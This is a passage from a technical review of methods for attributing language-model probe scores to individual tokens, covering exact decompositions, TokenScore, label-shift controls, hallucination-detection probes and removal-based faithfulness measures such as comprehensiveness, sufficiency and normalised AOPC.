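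Before the first layer, h_{i,i} is the token's embedding and all the other parts are zero. Attention is a weighted sum, so once the weights are known, it can act on each part separately. Normalisation divides the activation by its spread, so Oh and Schuler divide each part by the spread of the whole activation. In the feed-forward layers, they replace each unit's non-linear function with its tangent line at the actual input. The tangent's slope multiplies each part, and its constant term is added to c_i. After every step, the parts still sum exactly to the model's activation.

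Oh and Schuler use the split to study next-word prediction, but it works equally well with a linear probe. Applying w to each part gives a table with a row for each position and a column for each input token. Invented values for the film review show how it works, with b included in the "Other" column:

| Position | The | film | was | dread | ful | . | Other | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
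| The | −0.2 | | | | | | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| film | −0.1 | 0.5 | | | | | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| was | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | | | | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| dread | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 | | | −0.3 | 2.3 |
| ful | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | | −0.3 | 2.8 |
| . | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Column sum ÷ 6 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.35 | −0.02 | −0.32 | 1.00 |

Each row sums to the score for one token position, which is what an ordinary heat map shows. Each column shows what one input token contributed across all positions. The full stop's position accounts for 0.25 of the logit, but the full stop as an input accounts for −0.02. Almost all of that position's score came from "dreadful", which accounts for 0.85 as a position and 1.13 as an input. Some cells are empty because no position can receive anything from a later token.

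The method needs only one forward pass, but that pass takes more computation than an ordinary one. For a 100-token text, each layer requires 5,050 token-specific vectors plus 100 for the remainder, compared with 100 in an ordinary pass. Oh and Schuler note this as a limitation.

The split is exact because it treats the attention weights, the spreads and the slopes as fixed, but these also depend on the words. In "not good", the word "not" may work mainly by changing how later layers process "good". The split would then attribute the result to "good", although replacing "not" would reverse it. The totals therefore don't predict what would happen if a word were missing.

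Contributions are also harder to trace through Llama and Qwen models because their feed-forward layers multiply two functions of the activation, and there is no single correct way to divide a product among its inputs. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* had to approximate this division, and the contributions no longer summed exactly to the full output.

Oh and Schuler compared their importance scores with older measures on millions of word pairs and found only weak correlations. The scores agreed best with attention weights in the first layer and less with those in higher layers. Oh and Schuler attribute the drop in agreement to higher-layer attention connecting activations that already combine several words.

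An exact split can still produce surprising results. When the next word was a personal pronoun, the highest-scoring word referred to the same person or thing in only 26.6% of cases, compared with 36.8% for the most recent pronoun. The model may not rely much on the earlier mention, or the mention may affect attention weights, which the split treats as fixed.

### TokenScore

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* introduces TokenScore, a method that requires less computation, for probes that identify the relation between two named things, such as "crosses" for a bridge and a river. The prompt contains a text with both names left blank and an instruction to fill them in. The probe reads the model's state just before the model writes the second name. Because the full text with its blanks comes first in the prompt, the probe can also use words that follow the second name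 in the text.

The probe's inputs are the outputs of individual attention heads. The output of head h at position t is a sum over source positions j:

Δ_h(t) = Σ_j Δ_h(t, j), where Δ_h(t, j) = W_h · A_h(t, j) · V_h(j).

A_h(t, j) is the attention weight on position j, and V_h(j) is the vector that the head computes from the activation there. The matrix W_h converts the result into a vector of the same size as an activation.

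The probe uses only some of the numbers in these vectors, up to 3,000 for each relation. Suppose input m is coordinate d_m of the output of head h_m, and ΔW_m is its weight for the predicted relation minus the weighted average of its weights for the other relations. Then

TokenScore(j) = Σ_m ΔW_m · [Δ_{h_m}(t, j)]_{d_m}.

Suppose a single input has ΔW = 2, and the head gives "crosses" an attention weight of 0.6 and "Bridge" a weight of 0.4. If the corresponding coordinates of their converted value vectors are 1.5 and 0.5, their TokenScores are 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8 and 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. TokenScores over all positions sum to the predicted relation's lead over the weighted average of the others, excluding the bias. The calculation needs one forward pass and no gradients. Like Oh and Schuler's split, it takes the attention weights as given.

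Given five labelled examples of each of five relations, probes that read the attention heads separately identified the correct relation 89.7% to 91.1% of the time on four Llama and Qwen models, where chance is 20%. Probes that read the heads' combined output reached 75.1% to 86.8%, so using inputs that allow the score to be broken down did not reduce accuracy here. With only one example of each relation, the combined output did better, at 58.6% to 65.9% compared with 37.6% to 42.8% for separate heads.

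High TokenScores often fell on words that express the relation, such as "crosses", but also on words like "bridge" that merely tend to occur with it. To find out whether the probes relied on these co-occurring words, the paper used a harder task with 16 relations. It gave each word a lexical score, which measured how characteristic the word was of the predicted relation in the labelled examples, and compared these scores with the TokenScores.

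The average Spearman rank correlation was only 0.095 to 0.115, although nearly half of the total positive TokenScore (47.5% to 49.1%) fell on words with a positive lexical score. The paper counted an error as a possible word-cue shortcut if the correlation was at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive TokenScore fell on such words. Between 5.3% and 7.7% of errors met both conditions. The paper concludes that word cues may contribute to the probes' decisions but are not their main basis.

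This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 5.3% to 7.7% range covers only wrong answers, but a shortcut that usually works would mostly produce right answers. The lexical scores are noisy because they come from only five examples per relation, and this noise lowers the correlation. Mixing could lower it further. If information from "bridge" reaches the probe through a nearby comma, TokenScore assigns the score to the comma, and the comparison misses the probe's reliance on "bridge".

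The last problem is that TokenScore goes back only one attention step. It shows which positions the heads copied from, but V_h(j) comes directly from the input token only in the first layer. In later layers, it comes from an activation that is already a mixture of earlier tokens.

In one example, a text about the Norse sea serpent Jörmungandr gives "World Serpent" as another of its names. The annotators marked "World Serpent" as the child in a mother–child relation, but the TokenScores were higher on "Jörmungandr". Either name is a reasonable answer. The scores show that the heads copied information from positions in "Jörmungandr", but not which input words that information came from.

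Tracing a score further back means repeating the split at each earlier layer. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) does this for whole activations. It estimates how much each position contributes to every other position within a layer, then follows these contributions back to the input tokens. These estimates measure the overall amount of information from each token, including information that doesn't affect a probe's score. Explaining that score would require following only the part of each activation that affects it.

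## Checking token scores against known locations

Tracing a score back to the input doesn't establish that the highest-scoring tokens are the right ones. One way to check is to use texts whose decisive words are already known, either because people marked them or because the experimenter planted them, for instance by putting an error into a correct sentence. The check measures how well the high-scoring tokens match the known words.

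A good match shows that the scores help locate the right place, but not why the probe scores that place highly. If "London" gets a high score in "The capital of France is London", the probe may be responding to the falsehood, to an improbable word, or to a city that was usually the wrong answer in its training data. When people chose the location, a match also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A planted change gives stronger evidence, because any difference in scores between the two versions of the text must come from that change. The scores may still change at tokens other than the edited ones, as in the cotton T-shirt example.

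### Measures of agreement

Suppose an annotator marks "dreadful" in "The film was dreadful." With a threshold of zero, the probe highlights "film", "dread", "ful" and the full stop. Half of the highlighted tokens are correct, so precision (P) is 0.5, and both marked tokens are highlighted, so recall (R) is 1. F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), is therefore 0.67. Average precision, which doesn't use a threshold, is the mean of the precision at each correct token in the ranking. "Ful" and "dread" rank first and second, so average precision is 1. F1 is lower because the threshold is too low to exclude "film" and the full stop.

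Rank correlation compares the scores with a list that has a one for each marked token and a zero for the rest. The zeros are all tied, so even a perfect ranking can't reach 1. With k marked tokens out of n, and no ties among the scores, the highest possible Spearman correlation is

√(3k(n − k) / (n² − 1)).

The highest possible correlation is 0.83 for the film review but only 0.47 for a 25-token sentence with two marked tokens, so a correlation of 0.4 can be close to the maximum.

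F1 has the opposite problem, because its baseline rises with the share of marked tokens. If that share is m, highlighting every token gives a recall of 1 and a precision of m, so F1 is 2m/(1 + m). This baseline is 0.04 when 2% of tokens are marked and 0.73 when 57% are.

The right measure also depends on what the highlights are for. He et al. report a token-level miss rate, which rises when a probe scores a few keywords above the alarm threshold but leaves other informative tokens below it. Someone who wants to see only the decisive word would consider such sparse highlighting a success.

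### Swapped words in BERT

In 2021, Mohebbi and colleagues checked token scores against planted locations. They trained mean-pooled classifiers on each of BERT's 12 layers, with 100,000 training sentences per task, and scored tokens by gradient times activation. One task was detecting whether two neighbouring words had changed places. Accuracy rose from 57% at the first layer to 91% at the seventh. The dataset didn't record which words had moved, so they swapped random pairs themselves in the original test sentences.

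The scores concentrated on the swapped tokens, and their rank correlation with the swapped positions grew over the first few layers. The same positions in the unswapped sentences showed no such trend, so the words in the pairs didn't simply score highly regardless of the swap. Measurements made without the classifier were consistent with this. The change in activations at the swapped tokens varied across layers much as the classifier's accuracy did, and attention changed mostly around the pair. In a causal model, activations don't depend on later words, so those at the first word of the pair often couldn't reflect the swap.

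A second planted change reversed the order of two clauses, turning "the glass broke and i cut myself" into "i cut myself and the glass broke". No single word is wrong in the reversed version. The words "and" and "but" had some of the highest scores, and their activations changed much more than those of other words. An annotator might well have marked the verbs instead, and the high score on the conjunction would then have counted as a miss.

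For grammatical number, tense and sentence length, the highest scores went to tokens that few readers would mark. In the classifier for singular and plural objects, "a", "an" and "##s" scored highly, the last being an ending that BERT's tokeniser splits off words missing from its vocabulary. For tense, the endings "##ed" and "##s" scored highly. For sentence length, the full stop and BERT's end-of-text marker dominated in the later layers. These tokens are reasonable evidence, since "a" signals a singular noun and the position of the last token reveals the length, but a check against human marks on the nouns and verbs would have penalised the classifiers for using them. However, these rankings covered only tokens that occurred more than 128 times, which favours articles and endings over individual nouns and verbs.

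Mohebbi and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on a tenth of the data and compared the new token scores with the originals. Averaged over layers, the rank correlation was 0.79 for swapped words but only 0.54 for reversed clauses. Their conclusion that the classifiers themselves had no major effect on the patterns seems too strong, at least for reversed clauses.

### Training on token labels

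Mohebbi and colleagues trained their classifiers on sentence labels alone. *Try training token-level probes*, a post on the research forum LessWrong, describes a short experiment with labels for individual tokens. The experimenter had a Claude model generate roughly 500 questions, each with a true answer and a false one, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London." A smaller Claude model then marked the false tokens. The probes were logistic regressions on activations from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. Because the question comes first, the causal model can often detect the error at the false word itself.

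The experimenter trained probes in four ways:

| Training input | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | Whole answer | Classified answers well, but its token scores were unreliable |
| Last token's activation | Whole answer | Classified answers about as well, with diffuse token scores |
| Each token's activation | Whole answer, copied to every token | Classified badly |
| Each token's activation | Each token's own label | Mostly fired on the false words alone |

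The third probe probably failed because the early tokens of an answer contain no information about whether it will turn out to be false.

The mean-trained probe's highest-scoring token was the same in the true and false versions of an answer, so the high score can't have been marking the error. Weaker regularisation made the heat map sharper, but the high scores still fell on the wrong tokens.

The token-trained probe also classified whole statements better than the mean-trained probe, although it was trained on 114 statements and the mean-trained probe on more than 600. The two probes had different test sets, so the difference may be partly due to chance. If the advantage is real, it could be because each token label is a separate training example.

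The evidence is limited in other ways too. The experimenter chose the regularisation strength on the test set and lightly selected the examples shown. Even among those examples, the probe failed on Warsaw and Sofia. In a quick trial on statements in another format, the probe worked only partly. Claude wrote the text, so the scores can't show that Qwen intended to lie.

The labelling model probably biased the sample towards statements whose errors are easy to locate, because the experimenter dropped the roughly 30% of statements in which it marked no false token. The model also tended to skip full stops, so the experimenter avoided texts that contained them. This removed a position where context mixing often gathers evidence about the whole sentence, and where a token-trained probe might have done worse. The experiment also didn't include maximum-pooled or attention probes, which need no token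 labels and might locate errors better than mean-pooled probes.

### Labelled hallucinations

Larger projects have used token labels to find hallucinations, which are plausible but false details in a model's output. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, a Claude model with web search picked out entities, such as names, dates and citations, in long answers and checked each one. Every token in an entity received that entity's label. On answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct entities, the probe caught 65% of the false ones.

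These figures are based on the highest token score within each entity, with the entity boundaries given in advance. A probe could also give high scores to tokens between entities, or to the wrong part of a false date, without lowering its result. The figures therefore measure how well a probe chooses among candidate locations, but not whether it can find those locations itself.

The labels are costly and imperfect. A human annotator checked only 50 of them and agreed with 84%. In a second test, the team planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling model found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At similar error rates, if a quarter of the entities in a text were false, more than a third of the "false" labels would be wrong. Short trivia answers are easier to label, but probes trained on them had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers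 than probes trained on long answers, no matter how many short answers were used in training.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) scaled this up and separated finding a claim from judging it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled nearly five million entities in 76,849 answers by Gemma 3 12B. It labelled each entity twice, and if the two labels disagreed, the entity was counted as having insufficient information. A localisation probe, which is a four-layer transformer, predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it. An attention probe then estimates whether the whole entity is false.

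With Gemini's boundaries, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94. In use, with boundaries from the first probe, the two probes together caught 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of their flags were correct. When the model didn't insert corrections into its answers, the figures were 61% and 88%. Comparing these results with the AUROC doesn't show how much performance was lost by having the first probe find the boundaries, because AUROC and recall are different measures and further training had also changed the model that produced the activations. Still, a reader who saw only the AUROC would be far too confident that the highlights were complete.

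The matching rule was also lenient about location. A flag matched a hallucination if the flag contained the hallucination and more than half of either one overlapped the other. A language model judged the less clear overlaps. A flagged clause could therefore count as a correct detection even if only one date inside it was false. This suits a system that corrects claims, but 85% precision doesn't mean that 85% of the flagged words are wrong.

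Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, set a stricter test. Their classifiers used activations from ten attention and feed-forward blocks to label each token as the first in a hallucinated passage, a later one, or outside any such passage. The table shows the best F1 among five designs on each model's own text, along with the F1 from highlighting every token, which can be calculated from the token counts.

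| Model that wrote the text | First tokens, best F1 | First tokens, highlight all | Later tokens, best F1 | Later tokens, highlight all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (1.7B) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The 0.80 for TinyLlama is the highest score but one of the least impressive, because 57% of the tokens in that test set were continuations of a hallucination. The scores for first tokens are low but far above their baseline.

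AUROC makes the first tokens seem easier to find than they are. On SmolLM2's text, it was about 0.90, but the area under the precision–recall curve, which is similar to average precision, was only 0.33 to 0.37, compared with 0.024 for random scores. There were about 40 other tokens for every first token, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more wrong highlights than right ones.

Two of Gupta and Buscaldi's other results show how little a match explains. They had chosen the ten blocks because activations there differed most between factual and hallucinated text, yet one random set of ten gave an equal or better F1 in all four designs they retested. Locating the errors therefore didn't depend on using the blocks where they expected the signal to arise. Also, when Gemma 2 read SmolLM2's text, its activations located the first tokens better than SmolLM2's own, with an area of 0.47.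 SmolLM2 slightly outperformed Mistral on Mistral's text, 0.242 to 0.221, but that comparison rests on 57 first tokens and a single training run, and Mistral did better with the simplest designs. A probe can evidently find an error from the activations of a model that only read the text, so a match doesn't show that the model that wrote the error registered it.

Token labels can sometimes be produced without a search for each claim. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found medical tokens in training data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many more specific features. They labelled a token medical if at least two medical features were unusually active on it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with some medical activity. A linear probe on a small purpose-built model that reads text in both directions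 reached an F1 of 0.894 against these labels. They also found that token-level classifiers can learn from weak labels. These results are encouraging for topics, but a medical term is much easier to recognise than a false date. The F1 also measures agreement with labels that Rathi and Radford call noisy.

### Shifting the labels by one token

A probe trained on token labels may match them only because it can learn almost any pattern of locations. *Try training token-level probes* suggests a control for this, though the experimenter didn't run it. The control is to move every label by one token, then train and test an identical probe on the moved labels. If this probe does as well as the original, the original's match is no evidence that the activation at the false word itself is special.

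Moving the labels one token later tests whether the probe can recognise an error just after it has happened. Context mixing makes this feasible, so a good result would show that the signal persists beyond the false word. Moving them one token earlier puts the label for "London" on "is", where the text so far is identical in the true and false answers. If another model wrote the text, the activation at "is" can't reveal which answer follows, so any success must come from recognising where answers usually begin. That success measures how much of the original match the format alone could produce. If the model wrote the text itself, the activation at "is" may already contain information about the coming word, so the control is harder to interpret.

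Shifting the labels by one token also works as a control only when the labels are short. The shift moves a one-token label completely off its target. But the hallucinated passages in the SmolLM2 test average 12 tokens, so a probe that marked them perfectly would still have an F1 of about 0.92 against the shifted labels. For passages of that length, the shift should be longer, or the check should use only their first tokens.

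A related control tests whether a probe only detects position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two versions, following an idea by Hewitt and Liang, for probes that read activations along a model's written reasoning. The first gives every activation at a given position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the position. The second shuffles the real labels among texts but keeps each at its position, so a probe can learn only how common each label is at each position. The real probe's selectivity is its AUROC minus the control's. In token maps, the second version would expose a probe that had learned that errors tend to come at the end of an answer.

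*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between texts, which also preserves the order of labels within each sequence. On one of its tasks, the real probes reached 1.000 accuracy, while the controls averaged about 0.24, the level achievable from position alone. Such a gap rules out position and the probe's flexibility as explanations, but the probe could still be relying on a cue that regularly accompanies the labelled tokens, such as an unusual name in a false citation.

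## Checking token scores by removing words or activations

Only some properties have known locations in the text, but a removal test needs no such annotations. The tester removes the highest-scoring words or activations and measures how far the classifier's output falls. Removing a word from the text can give a different result from removing an activation from the probe's average.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

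The two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Let m(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted label for text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the highlighted words. A low sufficiency score is better, because it means the highlighted words are almost enough on their own to produce the prediction.

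In the earlier example, deleting "dreadful" lowered the logit from 1.0 to −0.2 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.45, so comprehensiveness is 0.28. If "dreadful" alone had a logit of 2.0, which is a probability of 0.88, sufficiency would be −0.15. It is negative because the neutral words had been lowering the average. For a probe, it is better to report these differences in logits, because the same fall in logit can change the probability by very different amounts. A fall of 2 takes the probability from 0.73 to 0.27 if the logit starts at 1, but only from 0.998 to 0.982 if it starts at 6.

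Token scores don't determine how many tokens to remove. DeYoung and colleagues first removed as many as annotators had marked on average in each dataset. They also removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averaged the resulting falls in the output. A deletion curve plots the output against the amount removed, and the average fall is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) adds a second curve by removing the lowest-scoring tokens first, and measures the area between the two. This is useful because the general damage from removing tokens affects both curves.

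On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues obtained these AOPC results for one classifier:

| Source of token scores | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Ranking the three non-random methods by agreement with annotators gives the exact reverse of ranking them by comprehensiveness, so a check against human marks can't replace a removal test. The random row is just as important, because a comprehensiveness score means little without a baseline. On a fact-checking dataset, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, only slightly above the 0.034 for random scores.

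### Dropping an activation from the pool

The quickest removal leaves the text alone and drops one position from the pooling step. Suppose that token has weight a and value v, and the logit is z. The other tokens supply z − av, and rescaling their weights to sum to 1 divides this by 1 − a. The logit therefore falls by

a(v − z) / (1 − a).

With mean pooling, each token's weight a is 1/n, which is 1/6 here. Dropping "ful" lowers the logit by (1/6)(2.8 − 1.0)/(5/6) = 0.36, which is less than its contribution of 0.47 because dropping a token shifts its weight to the remaining tokens. A token whose value equals the logit has no effect when dropped, however large its weight.

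The formula also covers softmax pooling and attention probes. It doesn't cover windows or the maximum, because dropping a token there can change which other tokens count. The table applies four rules to the same token scores. For the window, removing "ful" makes "dread" and the full stop neighbours.

| Pooling rule | Logit | Contribution of "ful" | Logit without "ful" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
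| Mean | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 2.25 | 1.38 | 1.73 | 0.53 |
| Best two-token window | 2.55 | 1.40 | 1.90 | 0.65 |
| Maximum | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.30 | 0.50 |

When the logit is the maximum token score, "ful" supplies all of it, yet removing "ful" lowers the logit only from 2.8 to 2.3, because "dread" has the next-highest score. If a text contained twenty copies of a word, all with the same top score, removing any one of them would change nothing, and a test that removes one token at a time would show no token to be important. Removing tokens cumulatively, from the highest score down, works better. Removing both "ful" and "dread" lowers the maximum to 1.5, and removing the full stop as well lowers it to 0.1.

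For a mean-pooled linear probe, this kind of removal checks only the arithmetic, because the token scores already determine every result. Removing the k highest scores always leaves the lowest possible average, so ranking tokens by score gives the best possible deletion curve. In the non-uniqueness example, one set of weights scored "ful" highest and the other scored the full stop highest, but each would give the best possible curve for its own scores, so such a curve is not evidence of faithfulness. The test is more useful when a display shows the wrong quantity, such as raw attention weights.

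Erasing only the probe's direction from an activation is circular in the same way, because the token's score then becomes the bias b for every token. Other directions may still carry the same information, so *Refit the Probe* recommends fitting a new probe to the altered activations before interpreting the result.

### Deleting a word from the text

Deleting a word and rerunning the language model does test whether the word caused the classifier's output. Every activation after the deleted word can change, so the token scores don't determine the result in advance. In the example, deleting "dreadful" lowered the logit by 1.2, 0.42 more than dropping its two activations from the pool did.

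*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* turns this comparison into a formal condition called agreement. Let Δ̂ be the change in the output that the attribution scores predict, and Δ the change that a fresh run produces. The attribution satisfies agreement if

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for every removal in a stated family, where ξ is a chosen tolerance. This is stricter than comprehensiveness, which depends only on the ranking of the tokens. In the example the error is 0.42 on a logit of 1.0, so the token scores would fail for any reasonable tolerance. A researcher could plot Δ against Δ̂ for a few hundred deletions. If the points lay close to the diagonal, an ordinary heat map would be a fair answer to the cause question for similar texts, and the extra runs would be unnecessary in future.

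A partial removal can show which route the information took. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) leaves selected tokens in place but stops later positions from attending to them. Stopping the positions after "dreadful" from attending to it would leave the scores of "dread" and "ful" unchanged and affect only the full stop's score. If that score fell to −0.2, as it did after deletion, the logit would be 0.72, and the indirect route through the full stop would account for 0.28 of the original logit.

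### Unfamiliar texts

Deleting a word can leave a broken sentence such as "The film was.", and the broken grammar may itself change the score. Sufficiency tests make this problem worse, since keeping only the top-scoring 5% of a review's tokens leaves disconnected words.

Short fragments also cause a problem for the probe, because it learned from averages over complete sentences, and an average over two or three tokens varies much more. Some models produce an extreme activation at the first token, which has a weight of 1/20 in the average for a 20-token sentence but 1/2 for a two-token fragment. A fragment's score can therefore change a lot for reasons unrelated to its words.

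*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* addresses this with a second condition, validity, which requires removals to be a kind of change that occurred in the model's training. So masks are valid for a model trained to fill them in, but zero vectors and random tokens usually aren't. If the scores match the effects of invalid removals, that shows only that they predict the model's behavior on inputs unlike those in its training.

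Researchers who probe a frozen model can't retrain the model to meet this condition, but they can train the probe on texts with random words deleted, which addresses the probe's part of the problem. The test then applies to the new probe, whose token scores may differ from those of the old one. The objection is also weaker for small deletions, since cutting one adjective from a long paragraph often leaves normal English. It is strongest for short sentences and for the far end of a deletion curve, where many words have been removed.

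Another option is to replace the word instead of leaving a gap. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could have stood at the position, weighted by how likely the language model considers it given the words on both sides. They compare the probability of the model's response with and without knowledge of the token. For a probe, the corresponding effect of the word at position k would be

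z(x) − Σ_u P(u | the other words) · z(x with u at position k).

Suppose "The film was … ." has three likely completions. "Good" has a probability of 0.5 and a classifier logit of −2.0, "bad" has 0.3 and 0.8, and "long" has 0.2 and −2.7. The weighted average logit is −1.3, so the effect of "dreadful" is 2.3, almost twice the 1.2 from deletion. The replacement sentences are all normal English, but the larger effect includes the difference between condemning the film and praising it, because the most likely replacement was praise.

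The average has to be taken over replacements for whole words. If only the "ful" in "dreadful" is treated as unknown, the preceding "dread" makes "ful" nearly certain, so its measured effect is close to zero. Trying every entry in the vocabulary would also take tens of thousands of runs per position, so in practice one would sample a few dozen replacements.

Deletion, masking and averaging define a word's absence differently. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement between attribution methods to these choices, and ask authors to report them. Substituting fixed or random values gives the same answer as averaging over likely values only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence never are.

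### Redundant words

Removal tests also underrate evidence that occurs more than once. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate this with two invented classifiers that take four yes-or-no features. The first outputs 0.7 if feature 1 or 2 is present, plus 0.3 if feature 3 or 4 is present. The second outputs 0.7 only if features 1 and 2 are both present, plus 0.3 only if features 3 and 4 are both present. Both classifiers output 1 when all four features are present.

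In the first classifier, removing feature 1 alone has no effect because feature 2 keeps the output the same. Edin and colleagues removed the features one at a time in every possible order and averaged the falls in output for each order. The best order gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6 for the first classifier and 0.925 for the second, so even an accurate explanation of the first classifier cannot score above 0.6.

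Comprehensiveness also falls when the evidence is spread more evenly across features, even without redundancy. In another pair of examples, with linear classifiers and exactly correct attributions, it is 0.90 when one feature supplies 70% of the output and 0.75 when the evidence is more even. Attributions for a probe that responds to a few keywords will therefore tend to look more faithful than those for a probe that responds to the tone of a whole passage.

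The limits vary just as much in real classifiers. On the same short reviews, the highest attainable comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second. Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any removal order can reach. Finding these two values exactly is feasible only for very short texts, since even ten tokens can be removed in 3.6 million orders. Their approximate search took about a minute for a text of 100 features, although one dataset needed a much wider search.

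Rescaling changed the ranking of models considerably on some datasets, with correlations (Kendall's τ) between the raw and rescaled rankings as low as 0.25. It mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model, where the correlations were 0.81 to 0.99. A researcher can therefore use raw scores to compare two attribution methods on the same probe, but needs rescaled scores to compare a mean-pooled probe with an attention probe. Edin and colleagues recommend rescaling even when comparing two copies of a model that differ only in their random seed.

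Redundancy can also make the two standard measures rank tokens in opposite orders. For example, a review might contain "dreadful", "awful" and "boring", and a classifier might output 0.7 if either of the first two words is present, plus 0.3 for "boring". Highlighting only "dreadful" gives a comprehensiveness of 0, because "awful" remains, and a sufficiency of 0.3. Highlighting only "boring" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.3 and a sufficiency of 0.7. "Boring" therefore scores better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better.

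Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change the scores predict and the actual change, over many random alterations of the input. It is close to the agreement condition, but averages the errors instead of limiting each one.

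Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures make a general idea of faithfulness specific in different ways, so the choice among them should be justified by how the explanation will be used. For a monitor that flags conversations, the choice seems fairly clear in two cases: sufficiency when a reviewer wants to read only the highlighted passage, and comprehensiveness when a user asks whether a message would have passed without one sentence.

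### Removing equal amounts

Comparisons between heat maps are also unreliable when the test removes different amounts of text for each map. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports this problem in a popular pair of "soft" removal measures. These measures treat each word's score, scaled between 0 and 1, as a probability, so they need no cut-off. In soft sufficiency, a word with a score of 0.8 stays in the input with probability 0.8, and otherwise a zero vector replaces its embedding. Soft comprehensiveness keeps the same word with probability 0.2. Both measures compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after the removal, and divide the change by the effect of zeroing the whole input.

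A method that gives high scores to everything therefore keeps more of the text and does better on sufficiency. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while three gradient methods kept 18 to 21. The random scores had a soft sufficiency (higher is better) of 0.132, compared with 0.087 to 0.089 for the gradient methods. Only Huang and Chan's own method beat random scores, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

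Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each text and method so that the average score equals a target π. All methods then keep the same expected share of words. Huang and Chan repeated the test for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws for each, and reported the area under the resulting curve. They used two models and five datasets.

With equal amounts, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models. They averaged 0.427 and 0.365, while the real methods averaged 0.459 to 0.505 and 0.419 to 0.467. Comprehensiveness separated the methods much less clearly. On one model, all nine averages lay between 0.490 and 0.520, with random in the middle at 0.499. On the other, random beat three of the eight real methods. Most methods beat random only when π was above about a half. Huang and Chan leave open whether the model needs more context than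 that to do the task, or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

Even with the correction, zero vectors replace the missing words, so the inputs are still unfamiliar. A second version of the test freezes the attention weights at their original values, so that removing a word takes away its content without redirecting attention. For a probe, the difference between the two versions' results would show how much of the effect of a word such as "not" comes from changing what later positions attend to.

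The same bias arises when someone colours every token with a positive score. This may highlight half the text for a mean-pooled probe but only three words for an attention probe, and removing half the text will nearly always do more damage. The bias also arises when highlights of different types are compared. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares highlighted tokens, pairs of tokens and longer spans, and adjusts the number of highlights so that each type removes the same number of tokens from a text.

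### Highlights without a signal

Removal tests can also miss a flaw in a heat map. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated texts of 20 tokens and labelled them at random, so the texts carried no information about their labels. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another used only commas and full stops, and in the third every text contained the same punctuation marks in a different order. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 such texts, with ten random seeds each. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance on new texts.

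Six attribution methods then scored the tokens. Since no position carried information, the highest-scoring token should have fallen equally often on each of the 20 positions. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method departed from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For plain gradients, the distance was 0.39 to 0.53 with BERT and 0.05 to 0.66 with ModernBERT. The 0.66 came from the texts of commas and full stops, where plain gradients were strongly biased towards the start. LIME was much less biased, at 0.15 to 0.24 with BERT and 0.03 to 0.12 with ModernBERT.

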